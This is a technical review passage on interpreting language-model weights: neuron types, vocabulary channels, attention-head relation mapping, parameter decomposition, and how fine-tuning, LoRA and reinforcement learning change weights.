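Zeroing a super weight shows that a model depends on it, but most weights have no visible effect on their own. To learn what a model's parts do, researchers therefore usually study larger units, mainly neurons and attention heads. Several groups have tried to work out what these units do from their weights, without running any text through the model.

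### A neuron as three vectors

In a gated feed-forward layer like Llama's, a neuron's gate row, up row and down column act as its gate, input and output vectors. When the layer receives a vector x, the neuron adds this to the model's running vector:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)\,w_{\text{out}}$$

Each dot product measures how strongly x points along one of the neuron's vectors. Together they determine whether the neuron adds or subtracts its output vector, and how much of it.

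All three vectors have the same number of entries as the running vector, so their directions can be compared. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) classifies neurons by the cosine similarities between these three vectors.

Suppose the running vector x has only two entries. The first is high when "review" is a likely next word, and the second is high when the next word is likely to be a verb. A neuron has gate vector [0,1], input vector [1,0] and output vector [1,0]. If x is [2,3], the gate product is 3, which SiLU turns into 2.86, and the input product is 2. The neuron multiplies 2.86 by 2 and adds the result, 5.7, to the first entry, so "review" becomes more likely. If x is [−2,3], the neuron subtracts 5.7 from the first entry, and "review" becomes even less likely. If the second entry is 0, the neuron does nothing.

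Gerstner and Schütze call this conditional enrichment because the neuron strengthens whatever is already present along one direction, but only when another direction is also present. With an output vector of [−1,0], the same neuron would push against the first entry, which is conditional depletion. They define six types, counting a cosine similarity as clearly different from zero if it is above 0.5 or below −0.5.

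| Input and output vectors | Output also parallel to gate | Output not parallel to gate |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Enrichment: strengthens the direction that activates it | Conditional enrichment: strengthens the input direction if the gate direction is present |
| Opposite directions | Depletion: weakens the direction that activates it | Conditional depletion: weakens the input direction if the gate direction is present |
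| Unrelated | Proportional change: adds or subtracts the gate direction, depending on the input product | Orthogonal output: adds a direction unrelated to either |

Only the size of the similarity between the gate and output vectors matters, because reversing the signs of both the input and output vectors flips the sign of this similarity without changing the neuron's behaviour.

The third similarity, between the gate and input vectors, follows from the other two if the vectors are exactly parallel or at right angles, but the vectors in real neurons don't align this exactly. For example, if the gate is [1,0], the input is [0,1] and the output is [1,1], the output has a similarity of 0.71 to both the gate and the input, although those two are at right angles. Gerstner and Schütze classify this as "atypical" enrichment.

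A neuron is very unlikely to pass the 0.5 threshold by chance, although they describe it as permissive. Two random vectors of 4,096 numbers, the length used in Llama-3.1-8B, almost always have a cosine similarity between −0.05 and 0.05.

### What the classification found

Gerstner and Schütze classified every neuron in 12 models of up to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. They give detailed results for Llama-3.2-3B, which they consider representative. In that model, 25% of neurons are "input manipulators", a term that covers every type except orthogonal output. The share reaches 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of the input manipulators, or at least a fifth of all neurons in the model, are conditional enrichment neurons.

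In all 12 models, the typical similarity between input and output vectors is positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. Gerstner and Schütze propose that early layers build up information about the text and late layers remove what the next prediction doesn't need, but they left the experiments that would test this, such as disabling a whole type of neuron, to future work. Earlier work on GPT-2, which has no gates, found depletion neurons mostly in the early layers instead. Conclusions from older, heavily studied models may therefore not carry over to current ones.

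In most neurons, the gate and input vectors are nearly perpendicular, possibly because this makes the neuron more selective. If both vectors are [1,0], the neuron responds strongly to any x with a large first entry. If they are [1,0] and [0,1], both entries must be positive for a strong positive response. The two vectors can then act as separate checks for the same concept, which lies along [1,1].

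The method covers every neuron with little computation, whereas Gerstner and Schütze note that an earlier classification covered only 1–5% of them. But the types describe how a neuron's output relates to its input, not its subject, so a conditional enrichment neuron could strengthen French verbs or programming keywords. The 75% of neurons in the orthogonal output category have the least informative label, although many of them show a weaker version of the same tendencies.

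### Translating neurons into words

Researchers often look for a neuron's subject by multiplying its output vector by the model's output matrix, which gives a score for how much more or less likely the neuron makes each token in the vocabulary. For one conditional enrichment neuron in OLMo-7B, the highest scores go to "well" and similar tokens. When Gerstner and Schütze ran 20 million tokens of text through the model, the neuron responded most strongly to the word "Oh", in a passage that continued with "well".

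They chose that neuron partly because it looked easy to interpret. Many other neurons have top tokens from several unrelated subjects. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces a method, ROTATE, to separate these mixtures.

ROTATE relies on kurtosis, which measures how much a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers. Five 1s and five −1s have a kurtosis of 1, while nine 0s and one 10 have a kurtosis of 8.1. A vector that represents a single concept should have high kurtosis, because it gives extreme scores to a few related tokens. To check this, Avrahamy and colleagues measured the kurtosis of neurons that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts. In Llama-2-7B, the median one had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers. In OLMo-7B, the figure was 95%.

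Starting from one of a neuron's vectors, w, ROTATE searches for a related vector v that minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda \log\bigl(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(vU)\bigr) + 1 - \cos(w,v)$$

Here U is the output matrix and vU is the list of token scores. The first term favours high kurtosis, the rest penalises moving away from the original vector, and λ sets the balance. After each search, the method hides the tokens with the most extreme scores so that the next search finds something new. Avrahamy and colleagues ran 50 searches per vector and called the results vocabulary channels. Combined, the channels reproduce the original vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

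Finding the channels requires no text, but Avrahamy and colleagues used text to describe them. They gave a language model each channel's top 50 tokens and passages that activated it strongly, and asked for a description. The descriptions are therefore based on behaviour as well as weights.

### Attention heads as tables of tokens

An attention head has four matrices, but its behaviour depends on two products of them. The query–key product determines which earlier positions the head attends to, and the value–output product determines what it adds to the running vector as a result. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, write the calculation as

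$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X W_{QK} X^{T}}{\sqrt{d/H}}\right), \qquad Y = A X W_{VO}$$

X contains one row for each position in the text, d is the length of each row and H is the number of heads in the layer. Softmax turns each position's scores into shares that add up to 1. Scaling the value matrix up and the output matrix down by the same factor doesn't change their product, so comparing products avoids one of the problems with comparing raw weights.

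A small copying head shows how this works. Suppose the vocabulary is "Anna", "Ben" and "runs", represented by [1,0,0], [0,1,0] and [0,0,1], and the head has these products:

$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0\\ 0&0&0\\ 4&4&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{VO} = \begin{pmatrix} 3&0&0\\ 0&3&0\\ 0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the text "Ben runs", the match between "runs" and "Ben" is 4, and the match between "runs" and itself is 0. If we ignore the division by √(d/H), softmax gives "Ben" 98% of the attention. The value–output product triples the vector for "Ben", so the head adds about 2.9 to the score for "Ben" as the next word. With "Anna runs", the head would do the same for "Anna".

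The diagonal 3s in the value–output product show that the head copies names. If they were negative, the head would suppress names that had already appeared. A head that turned countries into capitals would have its large numbers off the diagonal, for example where the row for "France" meets the column for "Paris".

In a real model, the entries of a vector don't correspond to individual tokens, so Elhelo and Geva translate the product into tokens by multiplying it by the embedding on one side and the output matrix on the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting table has about 16 billion entries per head. Their method, MAPS, checks parts of the table against lists of word pairs. For the country-to-capital relation, a head's score is the share of countries whose capital is among the highest entries in their row. In the Llama models, this means the top 25 entries, and a head counts as implementing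 the relation if its score is at least 15%.

Elhelo and Geva tested 20 relations on every head in six models: two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Pythia, plus Phi-2 and GPT-2 XL. The relations cover facts, grammar, translation and simple operations such as copying. Most of the heads they identified are in the middle and upper layers. In the Llama models, heads that share keys and values often implement the same relation. Their method, MAPS, also recovered name-copying and capital-city heads that earlier researchers had found in smaller GPT-2 models, and dozens of similar heads that nobody had reported.

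Searching with word lists can only find relations that someone thought to look for. Elhelo and Geva therefore also gave GPT-4o the most prominent token pairs for 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, and asked it to describe any pattern. It described one for 62% of the heads, with a range of 60–96% in the middle and upper layers and 20–60% in the early and last layers. When people checked a sample, GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern 80% of the time.

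Even a correct MAPS description covers only what a head would add if it attended to a given word, not when it attends to that word. MAPS analyses the value–output product, while attention depends on the query–key product. Many heads also have more than one function. Among the heads with at least one identified relation, the share with relations from several categories ranged from 11% in Llama-3.1-70B to 38% in GPT-2 XL.

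### Do the labels predict behaviour on real text?

The main objection to reading function from weights is that a label can describe the weights correctly and still be wrong about the model's behaviour. The directions a neuron responds to may rarely occur in real text, or other parts of the model may cancel its effect. In early layers, the running vector may not yet represent likely next words, in which case translating weights into tokens would be misleading.

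One of Gerstner and Schütze's examples supports the objection. They classified a neuron in OLMo-7B as a depletion neuron for the word "again", so it should make "again" less likely when the model already tends to predict it. But in some texts, the neuron made "again" more likely after "once", where it was a plausible continuation.

This happens because SiLU turns slightly negative numbers into slightly negative results. When "again" is weakly present, the neuron's gate product might be −1 and its input product 1. SiLU turns −1 into −0.27, so the neuron adds −0.27 times its output vector. That vector points away from "again", so subtracting it pushes the model towards the word. The weights determine this behaviour, but the label "depletion" leaves it out.

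Avrahamy and colleagues tested their channels more systematically, using 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. To measure faithfulness, they had a language model write 40 passages that fitted a channel's description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the matching passages. In the two Llama layers, 71% and 58% of channels passed, compared with 46% and 47% in Gemma. A random baseline scored 17–25%, and descriptions based on sparse autoencoders scored 33–49%. So the channels do contain information about behaviour, but more than half of those in Gemma failed a fairly lenient test.

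To measure completeness, they took passages that strongly activated a neuron and asked a language model which of five descriptions best explained each passage. One description came from the neuron's best-matching channel and the other four came from other neurons. The language model chose the correct description 49–60% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The test covered only the passages that activate a neuron most strongly.

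They also removed channels from the neurons' vectors. Removing a channel from the gate vector pushed the neuron's activation towards zero on passages matched to that channel and left it almost unchanged on other passages. The matching makes this result more likely, because each passage is matched to the channel that its vector points along most strongly, but it doesn't guarantee that removing other channels will have so little effect. When the model put an output vector's content into words, removing a channel from the vector cut the frequency of that channel's tokens by 87–90%, while removing a different channel increased it by 14–24%.

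These are good causal tests of what a vector contains, but weaker evidence of what the neuron contributes to the model's answers, because they measure the neuron's activation or decode its vector in isolation. The 200 neurons tested in Llama are about 0.04% of the model's neurons.

The tests of attention heads go further, because Elhelo and Geva measured the effect on answers. They first compared each head's MAPS score with its actual output on prompts such as "This is a document about England". In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.85 for countries and capitals and 0.95 for copying names, but much lower for some relations. For finding a word's last letter, it fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when the head could draw on the rest of the prompt. Some heads apparently change function with context, which a fixed label can't capture.

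They then disabled the heads that MAPS had linked to a relation and asked the model questions that required that relation. For comparison, they disabled the same number of random heads, and also tested the model on unrelated tasks with the linked heads disabled. The table shows accuracy for five relations in Pythia 12B.

| Relation | Intact model | Linked heads off | Random heads off | Unrelated tasks, before → after |
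|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89% → 90% |
| Year to following year | 92% | 0% | 87% | 83% → 79% |
| Copying names | 100% | 24% | 100% | 90% → 92% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92% → 63% |
| Copying | 100% | 68% | 100% | 95% → 88% |

Disabling the heads linked to capitals removed that ability completely and left performance on other tasks unchanged. The heads linked to comparatives evidently contribute to other tasks too. In the Llama models, the losses were often smaller, but for nine of 11 relations they were still larger than in both comparisons. Because the experiment could disable up to 150 heads at once in these models, or 250 in Llama-3.1-70B, it shows that MAPS finds a group of heads that matters for a task, but not that every label in the group is right.

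### How many individual weights can anyone explain?

Labels for neurons and heads don't show what share of a model's weights researchers can account for. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to measure that share one weight at a time in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They studied two ordinary (dense) models and two weight-sparse transformers, trained so that about 98% or 99% of their weights are exactly zero.

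The automated pipeline sets one weight to zero and records the passages where the model's predictions change most. It then gives those passages to a language model, which writes up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. Each rule is a short piece of Python code, such as a check for whether the current token is "import" or "from".

To score a rule, the researchers keep the weight at zero everywhere except where the rule applies. They call the share of the lost performance that this restores "recovery". Then they do the reverse, restoring the weight only where the rule does not apply, and call the result "inverse". The score is

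$$\min(\text{recovery},\ 1-\text{inverse})$$

Suppose that removing a weight increases the model's prediction error by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies reduces the increase to 0.0001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else reduces the increase only to 0.0009, inverse is 0.1, and the score is 0.9. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to at most half of positions. The limit on positions stops a rule from passing because it applies almost everywhere.

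*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a workshop abstract for the study, reports that 17–35% of nonzero weights are interpretable in the sparse models and 5–9% in the dense ones. Those figures come from a single check on text that the language model hadn't seen when it wrote the rules. The full paper adds a stricter check on ten more text samples.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One unseen sample | Ten unseen samples |
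|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The stricter figures are more reliable, because much of the apparent success in dense models depended on the particular sample used. In Pythia-70m, only 47% of the variation in scores between weights reflected stable differences, compared with 85–90% in the sparse models. The full paper's abstract gives a range of 12–31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any column in the table.

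The gap between sparse and dense models seems reliable, since it held for all four language models that wrote the rules. The percentages themselves are hard to take literally, because they varied by up to about 30 points across those four. They also exclude the zeros. Counting every zero as explained, since it does nothing, would raise the share for the Python model above 99%.

Individual weights can reveal details about a neuron that its activations don't show. One neuron in the sparse story model appears to respond to speech verbs such as "whispered". Some of its input weights increase its response to these verbs, but others reduce its response to "thought" and "believed" or make it depend on punctuation.

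Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that a rule shows when a weight matters, not what it computes. The results also depend on what the rules can express. For one weight involved in closing quotation marks, the best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, while a rule that could also use the previous eight tokens scored 0.83. A more expressive set of rules might explain more weights, including in dense models. Pythia-70m is the only widely used open model in the study, and about one in 250 of its weights passes the strictest check.

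### Dividing the weights differently

The low figures for dense models may mean that single weights are the wrong units. Parameter decomposition looks for better ones by splitting a weight matrix into a sum of simpler matrices. The matrix with rows [2,1] and [1,2] shows the idea:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2&1\\ 1&2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5&1.5\\ 1.5&1.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5&-0.5\\ -0.5&0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

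Removing the second part doesn't change the result for the input [1,1], and removing the first part doesn't change it for [1,−1]. Each part has a clear role, although every entry of the original matrix contributes to both results.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to a whole language model with a method called VPD. VPD splits a weight matrix into rank-one matrices, each of which detects one direction and produces one direction. There can be more of these parts than the original matrix has rows or columns. They are trained to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any given input.

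VPD also requires that the model still work when any combination of the unneeded parts is removed, wholly or partly. Otherwise, two parts that cancel each other out could both look unnecessary. Trying every combination is impossible, so it tests random ones and searches for the most damaging ones.

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and Bushnaq and colleagues trained it themselves. They decomposed all its matrices except the embedding and output matrices, 24 in total. This produced about 10,000 active parts, with an average of 205 needed at each position in a text. Many of the parts in attention layers extend across several heads, which suggests that a single head isn't always the right unit either.

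| Version of the model | Prediction error | Equivalent share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed parts, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed parts only | 2.94 | 12% |

The last column shows how far through training the original model was when it had the same error. With only the needed parts, the decomposed model performs about as well as the original did 12% of the way through training, so the parts labelled unnecessary still contribute to performance.

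This is clearer in the search for damaging combinations. After 20 steps, the model's predictions differed from the original's by 0.83 on a standard measure that is 0 when they are identical. After 160 steps, the difference was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that the decomposition fails under searches this long, but argue that complete resistance isn't necessarily desirable. They also used the parts to edit the model's predictions about emotions by hand, which is some evidence that the parts correspond to real functions.

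In a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers described the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Later results cast doubt on this. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tried VPD on single matrices from three public models and compared it with their own method, ASPD. They gave a language model four passages that activated the same part and a fifth that activated a different part, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

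| Model | ASPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 22% |

VPD performed close to chance on the two larger models. This comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, and VPD may do better when used to decompose all of a model's matrices together, as Bushnaq and colleagues did. But nobody seems to have shown that it works on a model this large.

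ASPD ties each part to a feature in the model's activations, similar to those in a feature dictionary, and trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's output on real text. This makes the parts easier to interpret, but the training doesn't require them to add up to the original weights. ASPD is therefore better at describing how the model uses a matrix on ordinary text than at accounting for everything the matrix contains.

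Cao and colleagues also tested the parts by deleting them from the weights. In Qwen3-8B, deleting the parts linked to a chosen feature affected that feature 6.7 times as selectively as deleting random parts did. For VPD, the ratio was 0.9, slightly worse than random. But by the researchers' measure, the change in the chosen feature was only about 5% of the change in other features.

Qwen3-8B appears to be the largest language model to which researchers had applied parameter decomposition by late 2026, and they decomposed only one of its matrices. That matrix holds about 0.2% of the model's parameters, and the parts that describe it contain 18 times as many numbers as the matrix itself. The largest model with all the matrices in its transformer blocks decomposed seems to be GPT-2 small, with about 124 million parameters. Cao and colleagues split its 72 matrices into 442,368 parts and matched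 some of them to a known mechanism for working out which person a sentence refers to. When they deleted one pair of parts, the attention pattern they had linked to that mechanism largely disappeared.

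## What does fine-tuning change in the weights, and how does that relate to behaviour?

Explaining a whole weight matrix means explaining everything the model learned in pretraining. Studying fine-tuning is a smaller task, because anyone with the weights from before and after can subtract one set from the other and examine only what changed.

### The size of a weight difference

If W₀ is a matrix in the original model and W₁ is the same matrix after tuning, the weight difference is W₁ − W₀. Its relative size is

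$$\epsilon = \frac{\lVert W_1 - W_0 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_0 \rVert_F}$$

The double bars mean the length of the flattened matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If tuning turns [3, 4] into [3, 4.5], the difference is [0, 0.5], which has length 0.5. The original has length 5, so the relative size of the change is 10%. The cosine similarity between the original and tuned lists is still 0.998.

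Cosine similarity can make a change look smaller than it is. When two matrices have the same length, their relative difference ε satisfies ε² = 2(1 − cosine), so a similarity of 0.99 corresponds to a relative difference of 14%. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* reports both measures for eight model pairings.

| Model | Mean relative size of difference | Cosine similarity by block |
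|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.6% | above 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.1% | above 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5% | above 0.999 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5% | above 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.5% | 0.998 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.9% | 0.998–0.999 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.0% | 0.991–0.995 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.6% | 0.990–0.995 |

The study's abstract slightly overstates its results. In the results, two of Qwen2.5-7B's 339 tensors, both small bias vectors, are unchanged, although the abstract says tuning changed every tensor. Llama-3.2-1B's difference is above 13%, which the abstract gives as the upper limit for all models. The sizes of the differences are also approximate, since a second table gives 1.6% for Mistral instead of 0.6%.

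The study also confirmed that the high similarities depend on tuning keeping the neurons in the same order. Shuffling the feed-forward neurons in one block of Qwen2.5-1.5B cut its similarity to the tuned version from about 1 to 0.002.

The size of the weight difference is a poor guide to how much behaviour changed. Mistral's weights differ by 0.6% between the model that continues text and the one that follows instructions. For Mistral's first version, released eight months earlier, the difference was 14%. Across the eight models, larger differences went with larger gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with a correlation of 0.82. But eight models is a small sample, and MMLU doesn't measure instruction-following, the main purpose of this kind of tuning.

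### Qwen2.5-Coder is not independent

The same abstract describes Qwen2.5-Coder, which has a similarity of about 0.64 to the general Qwen2.5 model, as independently trained, but Qwen's own documents contradict this. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the coding models as "derived from the Qwen2.5 LLMs" and further pretrained on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, about 70% of them code. Qwen's model card for the 14-billion-parameter version names Qwen2.5-14B as its base model.

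According to both Qwen and the body of the study, the 7-billion-parameter coding model started from the Qwen2.5-7B weights. The study also found similarities between 0.53 and 0.75 for other coding and mathematics models that Qwen made by further pretraining. So a low similarity can result from very long further training. However, all of these examples come from one model family, and other developers' models may behave differently.

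### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, freezes the original matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W_1 = W_0 + BA$$

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096. Training therefore adjusts 65,536 values instead of 16.8 million, a 256-fold reduction.

The product BA still has 16.8 million entries, and most of them are usually nonzero. LoRA restricts the update's rank, which is the number of independent directions it can respond to. Suppose B is a column with entries 1 and 2, and A is the row [3,4]. Their product has rank 1:

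$$BA = \begin{pmatrix} 3&4\\ 6&8 \end{pmatrix}$$

This update turns the input [3,4] into [25,50] and the input [4,−3] into [0,0]. The output is always a multiple of [1,2]. A rank-8 update can respond to at most eight independent input directions out of 4,096 and write to at most eight independent output directions.

Full fine-tuning produces differences of much higher rank. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* looked for the smallest pair of thin matrices that would reproduce the differences in three Qwen2.5 models to within 5%. In 87 of the 88 blocks, the thin matrices needed more numbers than the block itself. For Qwen2.5-7B, this implies a rank above four-fifths of the maximum.

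In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), Shuttleworth and colleagues found that full fine-tuning mostly kept a matrix's strongest directions, while LoRA often added strong new ones at nearly right angles to all the originals, which they call intruder dimensions. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, across several model families and training methods, tuning multiplies a matrix's singular values by nearly the same factor and rotates its input and output directions in a consistent way. Rotation leaves the singular values unchanged, so someone who compared only those values would miss it.

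These results describe the form of the update, but updates of different forms can work equally well. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite a finding that LoRA can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at rank 1. Much of the rank in a full update may therefore have little effect on task performance.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn high rewards more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after each kind of training. In ten models, reinforcement learning left 68.5–96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 6–15%. One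 of the ten was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained directly from its V3 base model, leaving 86% of the weights unchanged.

This is compatible with the finding that tuning changes nearly every tensor, because a tensor counts as changed if even one number in it changes. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with 95% of its weights unchanged still has nearly 840,000 new values. Mukherjee and colleagues found such changes throughout the models they examined closely, except in the normalisation vectors, which hardly changed. Though sparse, the updates had at least 99% of the maximum possible rank, unlike LoRA's low-rank updates. "Reinforcement learning" here includes DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without having the model write new ones.

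They then repeated two training runs, freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The new models matched the models from the first runs in 94.0% and 90.5% of weights, and every weight was within 0.0001 of its earlier value. Their average test scores were slightly higher. These runs trained the weights that full training had changed, whereas the experiment that ruined OLMo-1B trained only the very largest weights.

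#### Changes too small to store

Most open models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only about two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are 0.00012 apart. At a learning rate typical of reinforcement learning, one step moves a weight by roughly 0.000003, so the stored value would change only after about 20 steps in the same direction.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) measured how many weights changed at each step of reinforcement learning in five Qwen, Llama and Gemma models over 400 training steps. At each step, about 99% of the weights received a nonzero gradient, which is used to work out the direction in which to adjust them. But about 99% of the weights had the same bfloat16 value before and after the step. Reinforcement learning usually needs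 a lower learning rate than supervised fine-tuning to stay stable, which would help explain why it leaves more stored values unchanged.

Zhu and colleagues also question how Mukherjee and colleagues counted unchanged weights. In the original count, two weights were equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Near 0.001, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.0000076 apart, so a weight could move to the next value and still count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues instead used a test equivalent to checking whether the stored values were identical.

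| Tuned model | Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Qwen3-8B-Base | Supervised | 0.6% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Reinforcement | 69.5% |
| UniReason-Qwen3-14B-think-SFT | Qwen3-14B-Base | Supervised | 18.8% |
| UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL | Qwen3-14B-Base | Reinforcement | 68.3% |
| NV-ProRL-v2 | DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reinforcement | 36.3% |
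| UloRL-A3B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Reinforcement | 91.7% |

The gap between the two kinds of training remains under the stricter count, but it shrinks for some models. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate so that more updates were large enough to store, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), who report in *RL's Razor* that the sparsity mostly disappears with 32-bit storage, without any improvement in performance. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that updates to 32-bit weights can change every value, while updates made directly to bfloat16 weights lose small increments to rounding.

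Rounding also makes the retraining experiment less surprising. If a weight's bfloat16 value never changes during training, freezing the weight doesn't affect the model's calculations.

Precision alone doesn't explain which weights change. Common training software keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights in which small updates add up, so repeated updates in one direction eventually change the stored value. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that other developers had trained from the same starting model, using different data and algorithms. In one block, 55–60% of the weights that changed in either of two models changed in both, compared with 37–47% expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along particular rows and columns. Rotating the weights in a way that preserved the model's function removed this overlap, so the pattern seems to come from how the starting model arranges its weights.

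The claim about small subnetworks is therefore mostly right about the published files but misleading about the training. Most stored values stay the same, and an inspector can ignore them when looking for the cause of a change in behaviour. But the training computed updates for nearly all of the weights, and a different number format or learning rate would have changed many more of the stored values.

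#### Does sparse tuning preserve more of the original model?

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may preserve a model's earlier abilities because it changes fewer weights. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this kind of explanation. They trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, some with reinforcement learning and others with supervised fine-tuning, then tested the copies' other abilities. Among copies that had learned a new task equally well, those trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten less.

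The size, sparsity and rank of the weight changes did not consistently predict how much the models forgot. A better predictor was how far the tuned model's answers on the new task had moved from the original's, measured by KL divergence, which is 0 when two models make identical predictions. This measure accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small image-classification network. In the small network, it was also possible to work out which correct labels required the least movement from the original predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is causal evidence that the choice of training answers affects forgetting, and it counts against assuming that a sparse update is safe.

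The name of a training method can also mislead, because differently named methods can change the weights in almost the same way. Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, trained the same model on the same data with six methods. Supervised fine-tuning and two variants that filter or reweight the examples produced almost the same weight difference, with cosine similarities of at least 0.97. The difference from DPO was at right angles to theirs. DPO was also the most accurate method, solving 93.5% of school mathematics problems in the test, compared with 87–88%.

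### Adding and removing the difference

Measurements like these can show that a weight difference and a behaviour occur together. To show that the difference causes the behaviour, a researcher has to change the difference and see what happens. The simplest way is to scale it:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_0 + \lambda\,(W_1 - W_0)$$

We can multiply the weight change from fine-tuning by a number λ and add the result to the original weights. Setting λ to 1 gives the tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. Values in between apply part of the tuning, and negative values push the model the opposite way. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2023), Ilharco and colleagues called the weight change from tuning on one task a task vector. They found that adding task vectors could give a model several abilities at once, and that subtracting one could weaken an ability with little effect on others.

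This method requires the original model, or at least the difference between its weights and those of the fine-tuned model. The models must also share an ancestor so that their neurons line up. Because the method changes the weights and measures the result, it gives causal evidence about the difference as a whole, but it doesn't show which part matters.

*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* measured prediction error on Wikipedia text at values of λ between 0 and 1. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the error fell smoothly as the tuning was removed from all the blocks together. In Llama-3.2-1B it rose by about 2.7, mostly because of the last block. In the coding and mathematics versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B it rose by 6.7–7.8. A rise of 7 multiplies perplexity by about 1,100, so these differences can't simply be scaled down, even though the models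 share an ancestor.

The study also replaced all the sufficiently similar blocks in the tuned model at once with the original model's blocks. In Qwen2.5-7B, this meant replacing all 28 blocks, so only the parts outside them remained tuned. Scores on four multiple-choice tests stayed the same or rose slightly. In Mistral-7B, the same replacement changed three scores by at most three points but cut the score on a science test from 59.3% to 51.7%.

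Restoring the original blocks in Qwen2.5-7B should have little effect on MMLU, because the original model was already about as good at that test as the tuned one. A small effect therefore doesn't show that the tuning in those blocks has no purpose. According to the study, the text the two versions write can diverge after a few tokens. A fair test of what the tuning does would measure whether the model still follows instructions and refuses the same requests.

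### Comparing activations before and after tuning

Another approach is to run the same text through the original and fine-tuned models and compare their activations. This requires access to the original model, and on its own it shows only correlation, because an activation can change without affecting the answer.

One tool for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning is the crosscoder, a feature dictionary trained on both versions at once. It separates features that both versions share from those found in only one. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) review this work in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* and report that a growing number of studies suggest fine-tuning often adjusts existing abilities instead of creating new ones. Researchers also make coarser comparisons of the activations as a whole. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from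 Pretraining to Post-Training* links supervised fine-tuning and DPO to a change in how activations spread across directions and to better performance on text that resembles the tuning data.

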